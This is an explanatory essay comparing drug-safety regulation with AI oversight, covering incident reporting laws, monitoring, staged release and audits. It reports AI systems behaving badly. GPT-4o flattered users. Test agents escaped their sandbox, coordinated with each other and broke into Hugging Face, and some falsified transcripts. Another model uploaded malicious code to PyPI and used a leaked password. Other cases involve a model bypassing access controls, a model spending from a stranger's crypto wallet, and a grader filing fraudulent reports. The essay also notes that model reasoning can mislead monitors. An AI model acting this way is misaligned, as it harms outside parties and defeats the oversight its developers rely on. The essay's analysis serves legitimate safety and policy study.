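On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

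According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's results on the company's standard test questions generally looked good before release, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of them measured sycophancy. The only doubts came from some of the staff who try out each new model by hand, who said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

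Users soon complained about the model's tone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Merck and the FDA also gave a product the benefit of the doubt, despite a much stronger warning sign than a tester's unease. They took years to resolve the question, while OpenAI took days. OpenAI had an easier job, because anyone who chatted with the model could see the flattery, but no patient could tell whether rofecoxib had caused a heart attack. Going back to the old version also caused little disruption for OpenAI's customers.

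OpenAI had compared the new version with the old one among users, much as a drug trial compares two treatments, but it measured things like thumbs-up ratings and which answers people preferred. A flattering model does well on those measures, so a larger trial would only have made the misleading result look more certain. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, so the same bias probably affected the training and the test.

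OpenAI had tested each of the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. In its early assessment, the changes may have caused the sycophancy in combination, as two medicines that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. OpenAI tested the combined version before release, but those tests did not measure sycophancy.

The company has since added such a measure, and says it will now block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the numbers look good. In January 2026, OpenAI described a way to look for faults after release. AI judges examine conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the company's rules for its models. This is a form of active surveillance, but it would probably miss a sycophantic model, because flattery tends to improve people's mood.

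### Small percentages of 800 million people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society converted the first two percentages into numbers of people:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
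|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These rates of distress among users don't show that ChatGPT caused any of it. Many of these people would have been unwell anyway, and some may have turned to a chatbot because they were unwell. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT. If using ChatGPT made suicidal planning a tenth more common, about 110,000 of the 1.2 million people would be extra cases, but nobody could tell which ones. If ChatGPT instead helped some people through a crisis, the total might look much the same.

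The closest parallel is a drug that slightly raises the risk of a common illness, as rofecoxib did with heart attacks. Individual reports are a poor guide to that kind of harm. One family alleges that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. Like a spontaneous report about a drug, the allegation is a reason to investigate, but it can't show how often such harm occurs.

The percentages are also uncertain because the signs are rare. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 users who show no sign of psychosis or mania, 400,000 of the 560,000 people in the table would be false alarms. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms so that it misses fewer real cases. It also warns that some users show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together.

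Earlier tests had shown little about most of these conversations. OpenAI had long tested how its models respond to suicide and self-harm, but only now added psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to its standard tests. On a new set of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time, and the updated version 92%. OpenAI chose conversations that models tend to handle badly, so the older version would have done much better on typical ones. But a random sample would have been of little use, because only about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania.

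OpenAI estimates that the update cut unsatisfactory responses in real conversations by 65% for mental health and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. This is encouraging, but it measures what the model wrote, not what happened to the person afterwards. Like tumour shrinkage in a cancer trial, it is an early measure that may not predict a real benefit. It is also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians who rated the responses agreed only 71 to 77% of the time.

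### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. But the agents could install software from an internal service, and they found ways to message each other and reach the internet through that service.

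METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

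Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so this was not an audited product failing in use. The misleading test result was for the sandbox in which the agents worked. It had passed OpenAI's tests, but the agents were more persistent than the testers had been and got out by combining several flaws that nobody had known about.

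OpenAI could have acted earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents going online when they shouldn't have been able to. The staff who dealt with an outage of the software service in early July did not understand why this mattered. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents were communicating and online again, and on July 11 they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

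Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, without yet knowing who was behind it. OpenAI stopped the tests after a security alert on July 19 and connected its own agents to the attack the next day, about seven weeks after the first sighting. Of these AI cases, this delay most resembles the one over rofecoxib, because people inside the company already had a warning.

OpenAI was not running its usual monitors of the models' written reasoning during these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it has improved its monitoring since the incident, partly in response to it.

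METR's investigation had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They focused on one week of activity and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from exceptions it notes.

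METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, making it appear that they had run a different command. Unlike a drug, an AI agent can therefore alter the records that investigators use to evaluate it.

### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began on July 23 and had found three break-ins by the next day, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. A fourth break-in, from January, was not discovered until August. In every case, an outside partner's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, although the model had been told it was offline.

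These incidents happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model, so it already had the evidence. A drug company would be in a similar position if patients fell ill during its trial and no one read their charts.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get its fictional target to install malicious code by uploading the code to PyPI, a real public library of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of these systems leaked a password, which the model used to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

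Anthropic first thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. To test this explanation, it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems, whereas the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real during the incident. Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged this more often but took the same actions about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the code by its original route.

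By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task. In July, Anthropic had also cautiously taken it as a sign that newer models behave better when one of the other models stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. It later corrected this, having rerun that moment many times and found that the model usually continued the attack.

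Merck had also preferred a harmless explanation, that naproxen protected the heart, but had no quick way to test it. Anthropic could rerun the incident with one detail changed, and revised its explanation in about six weeks.

### What the audit had shown about Mythos 5

Anthropic's pre-release audit had found milder forms of the same behaviour in its models, but it did not reveal that misalignment could be this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that both gave conflicting clues about whether the surroundings were real and set a task with no permitted solution. A larger audit of the same kind would have missed the danger too, just as a larger drug trial would still miss a harmful interaction with a second medicine if it left out patients who take that medicine.

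When Anthropic later built a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. At that rate, an auditor who had thought of the scenario would have had about a 97% chance of seeing the problem within two runs. The rates for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were 31% and 33%. These figures don't apply to ordinary use, because the AI model running the test was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right when they said they were in a simulation.

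Anthropic had one small warning before release. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, the second without some exercises designed to teach the model to respect limits. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and the version scored about as well as the earlier Mythos Preview. Staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now says removing the exercises was a mistake.

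The difference between the two versions could have been due to chance, but as in a small drug trial, that did not show they were equally safe. As with GPT-4o, the people who tried the model preferred the version that turned out to be worse. Anthropic's choice was defensible at the time, because it had little evidence that the exercises helped and some weak evidence that they made the model lazier.

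Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incident. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterward, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. How many actions a monitor flags can therefore depend on what the tested model writes about itself, and an auditor who tested this monitor on transcripts with more candid reasoning would have overestimated its sensitivity.

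### Harm during the trial

The models in the Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins were running without the safeguards that customers get, so the incidents don't show that customers were getting a product that attacks strangers' computers. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks.

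The nearest medical parallel is an early trial that goes wrong. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered multiple organ failure within hours of receiving an experimental antibody that had seemed safe in monkeys. The drug never reached the market. Unlike Hugging Face, the volunteers had agreed to take part. Testing a capable agent can harm people outside the test, even before the model is released.

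Testers sometimes give a model internet access on purpose, as in one test by the UK's AI Security Institute. On August 4, the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during that test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Nineteen published cases

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing individual cases of misbehaviour under a voluntary scheme it describes in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases by mid-October. They dated from January to October 6, but most happened in May or June and came to light months later.

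In one case that OpenAI rated as critical, an internal model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning contained repeated questions about whether this was ethical. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers as correct. In training, that kind of mistake can reward behaviour that the developer wants to prevent.

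In another case, on June 26, a model being tested found the details of someone else's cryptocurrency wallet online and made a payment from it to complete its task. OpenAI discovered this in September. In the October case, a model acting as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation.

These three cases also arose in testing or internal work. They resemble adverse events that investigators recorded during a trial but examined only long afterwards. Withdrawn drugs often stayed on sale for years after the first published report of a reaction, but in most of these AI cases the delay came before anyone at the company knew of the problem. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, but by then some of the evidence was three months old.

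### Why the cases give no failure rate

The public learns of a case only if someone notices it and discloses it. Starting in mid-May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI knew about the incident but did not disclose it because it was similar to ones the company had already shared. It became public because outside researchers documented it. Fortune (2026) reported data showing that the agents had reached more websites than OpenAI had described. Disclosure was voluntary, and Tyler Johnston of the watchdog Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not have covered these events.

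Comparing companies by their number of known incidents is misleading because some companies publish more of their incidents than others. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may or may not misbehave more often, but the company had published more cases that METR could use.

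To calculate how often audits fail, researchers would need to know how many audits looked for a harm and didn't find it, and how many of those models later caused it. Nobody has either number, and a list of failures can't provide them, just as the list of 462 withdrawn drugs could not show how often alarming reports are wrong. Several of the AI cases would not belong in the calculation anyway. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so GPT-4o never passed one, and the research model behind the Hugging Face attack was never a candidate for release.

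A single case can still prove that a model can do well on a particular set of tests and have a serious fault, and it can give auditors something to test for. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and ran it on eight of its production models, none of which attacked. A variant of one model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs. The simulation can therefore detect this behaviour in at least one model that has it. This makes the eight production models' results more informative than if no model had ever failed the test, though evaluation awareness could still have affected them.

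## Which parts of the drug system have been adopted or proposed for AI?

OpenAI published its 19 cases of misbehaviour voluntarily and left out at least one other that it knew about. The law sets out which harms drug companies must report and how quickly. California and the European Union now impose similar duties on AI developers, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. Lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have adopted or proposed other parts of the drug system, such as phased testing, outside inspection and approval before sale.

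### A reporting system for AI failures

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues describe how a government reporting system for AI could work. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems in health, transport and digital security, and compared the rules of 11 systems, including the FDA's.

Under the proposal, developers of the main models would have to report, because they know most about how a model behaves and fails. Ordinary users and businesses that build on the models could report voluntarily. The FDA already divides duties this way for drugs and medical devices. At first, developers would have to report only severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model, and security breaches. A central office would pass each report to the agency with expertise in the field. For example, a report of a fault in an AI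 medical device would go to the FDA through its existing system, and a report of one in an aircraft would go to the aviation authorities.

Several of these choices respond to problems that drug regulators know well. Voluntary reporting misses most events, so developers would have to report the worst ones. Many trivial reports can bury the important ones, so the list of events that must be reported starts short. Legislators would review the list regularly, since a definition written for today's models may not fit later ones.

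Companies also stay silent because they fear lawsuits and fines. Gailmard and colleagues propose a *safe harbour*, which would protect a developer from punishment if it reported promptly and openly and had not been wilfully negligent. They base it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection against losing their licences.

The protection may suit pilots better than AI companies. A pilot usually reports a slip on a single flight, whereas an AI company might report that it had mistakenly connected its tests to the internet and broken into several businesses' computer systems. If the company was careless but not wilful, the safe harbour could spare it a fine that would have made it more careful. But without the safe harbour, the regulator might never hear about the break-ins.

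A short list of severe events also lacks one of the strengths of drug reporting, which is that doctors can report any reaction they suspect, even one that nobody anticipated. A list written in early 2025 would probably not have included sycophancy. Gailmard and colleagues would let voluntary reports cover such cases, but acknowledge that with a narrow list, scarce staff could end up working on more speculative harms.

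### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Drug companies generally get the same amount of time to report a serious reaction. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines.

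| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
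| Highest fine | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The definitions differ more than the deadlines do. A drug company must report a single death if it suspects that its drug was the cause. In California, an event counts as a critical safety incident if it is one of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
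- a catastrophic risk comes true, which roughly means that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

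Few of the AI cases from 2025 and 2026 clearly fit. The flattering version of GPT-4o does not. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and whether a test of hacking ability was "designed to provoke" what the agents did.

The European definition is closer to the one for drugs. It covers any incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the code, a developer should report an incident if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved. It has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious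 cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. A developer might therefore have to report a single user's suicide if it thought its chatbot was reasonably likely to have contributed.

The code also asks developers to look for incidents in press and police reports, social media posts and research papers, and to make it easy for users to report them. Drug companies similarly search medical journals for reports of side effects. But developers can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

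Drug companies also have to report harms that occur during trials. If a patient in an American trial dies from an unexpected reaction that the company suspects its drug caused, the company must tell the FDA within seven days. This matters for AI because many of the known incidents happened during testing or internal work. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company applies the Californian and European rules, covers models it has released. In some cases it also covers models in internal use, but only for the risk that they get around human oversight.

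Shortening the reporting deadline helps less than it seems to, because the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took more than two months to discover that a model had paid from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Even if the law had covered this case, cutting the deadline from 15 days to three would have saved only 12 days. Requiring the developer to search the transcripts promptly would have saved more time.

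The public will see little of what developers report. California law exempts AI incident reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised summary each year. The FDA, by contrast, lets anyone search its reports on drugs, but leaves out the written narratives.

### Would AI reports come with user counts?

Gailmard and colleagues warn that reports of harm from AI, like reports of harm from drugs, could not show how often a harm occurs unless regulators also received statistics on how people use the models.

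Those statistics already exist. The developer of a hosted model processes every request, so it can count conversations, and usually accounts, far more exactly than anyone can count the people who take a drug. Suppose a regulator receives 12 reports about one model and three about another. If people had six billion conversations with the first and 500 million with the second, the rates are two and six reports per billion conversations, so the second model has three times the rate despite having fewer reports.

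The counts would also make silence more informative. Suppose a model has a billion conversations and nobody reports a certain kind of failure. If people would report 6% of such failures, as doctors do with adverse drug reactions in the typical study, the rule of three puts the upper limit at

3 / (1,000,000,000 × 0.06) = 1 in 20 million

The 6% is only an assumption, and the true share could be far lower for a failure that users don't recognise.

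In California, a developer's incident report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report does not have to include usage figures, so the state could work out an incident rate only if it got the number of conversations some other way.

Regulators would also need counts for each kind of use, not just totals, because a model that mostly writes emails has fewer chances to delete a database than one that mostly works as an agent. Developers know less about how their model is used when another company builds a product on it. They can count the product's requests, but one person may generate thousands of them. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can count the users, and reports on that model would be as hard to interpret as reports on a drug.

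### Watching real use

AI developers can look for problems without waiting for reports. They already run automated monitors on their traffic, mainly to catch misuse such as hacking or fraud, and they can search past conversations for faults in the model. OpenAI has used such searches to measure how often its models misbehave and how many users show signs of distress. These searches resemble the FDA's searches of insurance records through Sentinel.

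In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a more private method. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. The software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a short description of each group. Analysts see these descriptions instead of the conversations. Clio discards any group with too few users, since a description of a small group could identify someone. This also removes rare events, so Clio is better suited to finding trends in common uses. If a model gave dangerous medical advice to four people in a month, those conversations might never form a group large enough for an analyst to see.

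Privacy also limits which conversations developers can study. Some business customers have contracts that bar the developer from keeping records of their conversations, and many individual users don't let the company use theirs to improve its models. OpenAI's replay study left out both groups. If businesses give models more access to important systems than individuals do, developers may know least about the uses where a failure would do the most damage.

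Outsiders can see far less. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) points out that private companies hold most of the information about how models perform after release, and that policymakers and the public have no access to it. Researchers can use chats that people have agreed to share, but these contain little of the work that agents do. Courts can sometimes force a company to disclose more. In 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to give *The New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy.

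In Sentinel, insurers keep their records and return only totals. AI developers could similarly report failures without handing over conversations. A regulator could write one automated judge, have every developer run it on its own traffic, and collect the number of failures for each model and type of use. None of the laws described above requires this.

The arrangement would be harder to trust than Sentinel, though. Insurers don't make the drugs the FDA is checking, so they have little reason to distort the totals, whereas a developer would be testing its own product. The developer could also train its next model to pass that particular judge's test without removing the fault. The regulator would have to change the judge from time to time, keep part of it secret, or send inspectors to check that the developer had run it properly.

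### Releasing a model in stages

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI described stages for its models that resemble the phases of a drug trial. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company now also prepares *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

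OpenAI has also added protection at the research stage. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains them without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The closest medical equivalent is an isolation ward rather than a drug trial, because the purpose is to keep the model from reaching anyone outside.

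OpenAI's stages differ from trial phases because OpenAI reviews its own models, while drug trials have outside oversight. The FDA can forbid a company to begin human testing or order it to stop, and large trials often have an independent safety board, such as the one that recommended ending the rofecoxib trial in 2004. OpenAI's staff also differ somewhat from phase 1 volunteers, because an agent they use can harm people who never agreed to take part.

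Staged release to customers can reduce harm considerably. The model that has 100 million conversations a day and fails in 1 of every 10,000 would fail about 10,000 times on the first day if every user had it. If the developer first offers it to a random 1% of users, it will fail about 100 times. Even a monitor that catches only 30% of failures would flag about 30 of those, which should be enough for the developer to stop the release. If a monitor that would catch every failure finds none in the first million conversations, the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million.

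No drug company could learn this much in a day. But the method works only for harms that appear quickly. A user who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot over six months would seem fine after a week. Hostile users may also wait for the full release before attacking, and an event that makes every copy fail at once may not happen during the trial period.

The early users also have to resemble the later ones. Restricting Mythos to vetted customers limits misuse, but their experience is weak evidence of how the model would treat a lonely teenager, just as a trial in healthy adults is weak evidence of how a drug would affect elderly people.

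Developers who publish a model's weights can release it in stages, though they cannot recall a version once it is out. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse before releasing each larger one. If it had found a problem, it could have held back the next size.

### Who checks the developer?

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to pass a law requiring large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it.

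The federal government has asked for faster but weaker measures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they also promised to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

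More than a dozen advocacy groups had already told senators that such promises were not enough. They wrote in a September 16 letter that audits "must be both mandatory and conducted independently" (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026).

An "audit" in these laws and promises can mean testing the model or checking whether the company followed its own safety procedures, so it need not be the kind of pre-release audit described so far. The FDA does both for drugs. Its reviewers analyse the trial data, and its inspectors visit some of the clinics to compare the company's figures with the patients' original records. A procedural audit can't show that a model is safe, because the procedures may be inadequate, but it can find evidence that the company has overlooked. Anthropic's transcripts contained evidence of its models' break-ins for months before anyone recognised it. An auditor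 could not have found that evidence from the system card alone, but might have found it sooner by sampling the transcripts.

Auditors also need to be independent of the company they examine. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Drug companies also pay large fees to the FDA, but they can't take their application to a different regulator if they expect a bad result.

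Government testers can also come under political pressure. The US government's AI testing centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement could let an administration influence the verdict if it wants a model released quickly or wants to punish its developer.

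### "Just like an FDA drug"

The idea of licensing AI models is older than most of these laws. In 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed requiring developers of sophisticated models to hold a licence. Developers would have had to maintain programmes to manage risk, test models before deployment and report adverse incidents, according to the Office of Sen. Blumenthal. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI also advocated licensing for powerful models at the time.

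The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued for an FDA-style system that year in *Safe before sale*. It said developers should have to show that their models are safe, rather than regulators having to show that the models are unsafe. It also wanted regulators to examine the evidence directly and to keep doing so after release. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, also drew on the FDA comparison in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It stressed that a regulator has most power before a product goes on sale, because the company needs the regulator's consent, and that this power makes companies produce evidence that would otherwise not exist.

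The history of rofecoxib supports the point that a regulator has more power before approval than after it. The FDA spent nearly two years on a label change after approving the drug, whereas before approval it could have withheld its consent until Merck had run another trial. But requiring approval has limits, since the FDA did approve rofecoxib.

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the Trump administration was studying an executive order on AI models that might create security vulnerabilities. He wanted such models "released to the wild after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The government's testing centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations by its own count, some of them on unreleased models, according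 to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026).

Hassett's description was wrong about both drugs and the order. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its known risks and does not ask for proof of safety. The draft order let developers choose whether to take part, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*. President Trump still cancelled the signing an hour beforehand because the order might slow innovation.

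President Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that called for a classified process to measure how well models can hack and to decide which of them count as "covered frontier models", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, denied that this could grow into an "FDA for AI". He said the order expressly forbids a new licensing scheme, the conservative site NewsBusters reported.

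In practice, the government has since come closer to requiring approval than Sacks suggested. Ten days after the order, an export-control directive suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". An informal system like this can stop a model quickly, but developers have no published standard to meet and may have no clear way to appeal.

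### The bills before Congress

Proposals in Congress became stricter between June and December 2026. A draft federal law in June proposed a voluntary testing programme and would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July for a testing framework before deployment. By September, senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would still override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In early December, there were three main proposals, none yet law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let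 the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the July version, which based developers' duties on their size. Every developer of a frontier model would publish a report on the model's abilities and risks and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use. The very largest would have to work with an *independent verification organisation*, a private body that the government licenses and oversees. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

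King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that these verifiers would assess whether the developer has a safety framework that adequately reduces catastrophic risk when followed. They would not apply a fixed list of tests. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, an attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. This reverses the burden in drug law, where the FDA can keep a drug off the market by withholding consent. Under the July version, the government would have had to persuade a judge. The revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards.

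Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, is the closest of the three to drug approval because developers would need a licence to release an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on independent verification organisations for the testing, so the government would judge evidence that others had produced. The FDA also judges evidence produced by others, but the drug company itself runs the trials.

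The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test a model before the developer used it internally and again before release, and the model would have to meet government standards. Testing before internal use resembles the FDA's role at the start of human trials, a stage that MONITOR's approval before release does not cover. This difference is substantial because many of the 2026 incidents involved unreleased models. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

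*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the bill would require incident reports and give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. That authority would begin almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most other measures would take 18 months. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months, so the rules would probably first apply to models several generations newer than those the drafters had in mind.

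Developers have also tried to shape the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now.

### What opponents say

Approval delays good products along with bad ones. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the US drug law of 1962 had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them more effective on average. Other researchers attribute part of that fall to other causes, but patients did sometimes die waiting for a drug that worked. The FDA normally aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application. A ten-month review would have lasted longer than all three versions of Fable.

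Delaying updates could also make AI less safe. Requiring a regulator to approve every update would have made users wait longer for OpenAI's improved responses to mental health crises. But the flattering version of GPT-4o was also an update, and a review might have stopped it. A regulator could approve urgent safety fixes after a quick check, but it would need a way to tell them from other changes.

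Requiring approval may favour large firms, which can more easily pay for testing and lawyers. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a full application for a new drug. When OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, critics suspected that it wanted to keep out competitors. Lawmakers have tried to avoid favouring large firms by exempting smaller companies, often those with revenue below $500 million. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a small company could release a powerful model and the exemption would leave it unchecked.

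The lack of an agreed standard of proof is harder to fix. Before selling a drug, a company generally has to show in well-controlled trials that the drug works, and it can agree with the FDA in advance on what would count as success. AI has no equivalent. The opinion article in the *Washington Examiner* argues for private verifiers instead of government tests on the ground that "the tests don't exist yet". King similarly prefers a flexible assessment to technical standards written into law, because those standards might soon be out of date.

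This objection is strong, but it relies on a standard that drug regulators don't meet. The FDA has a fairly precise standard for benefit but no single number for safety. Its reviewers decide case by case, for example, whether a given amount of liver damage is acceptable in a drug for a given disease. AI regulators would have to make similar judgements with much weaker measurements.

If no one knows which tests predict harm, private verifiers don't know either, and competing verifiers may give different answers. Competition might produce better tests, but developers would also have a reason to choose the verifier with the easiest ones.

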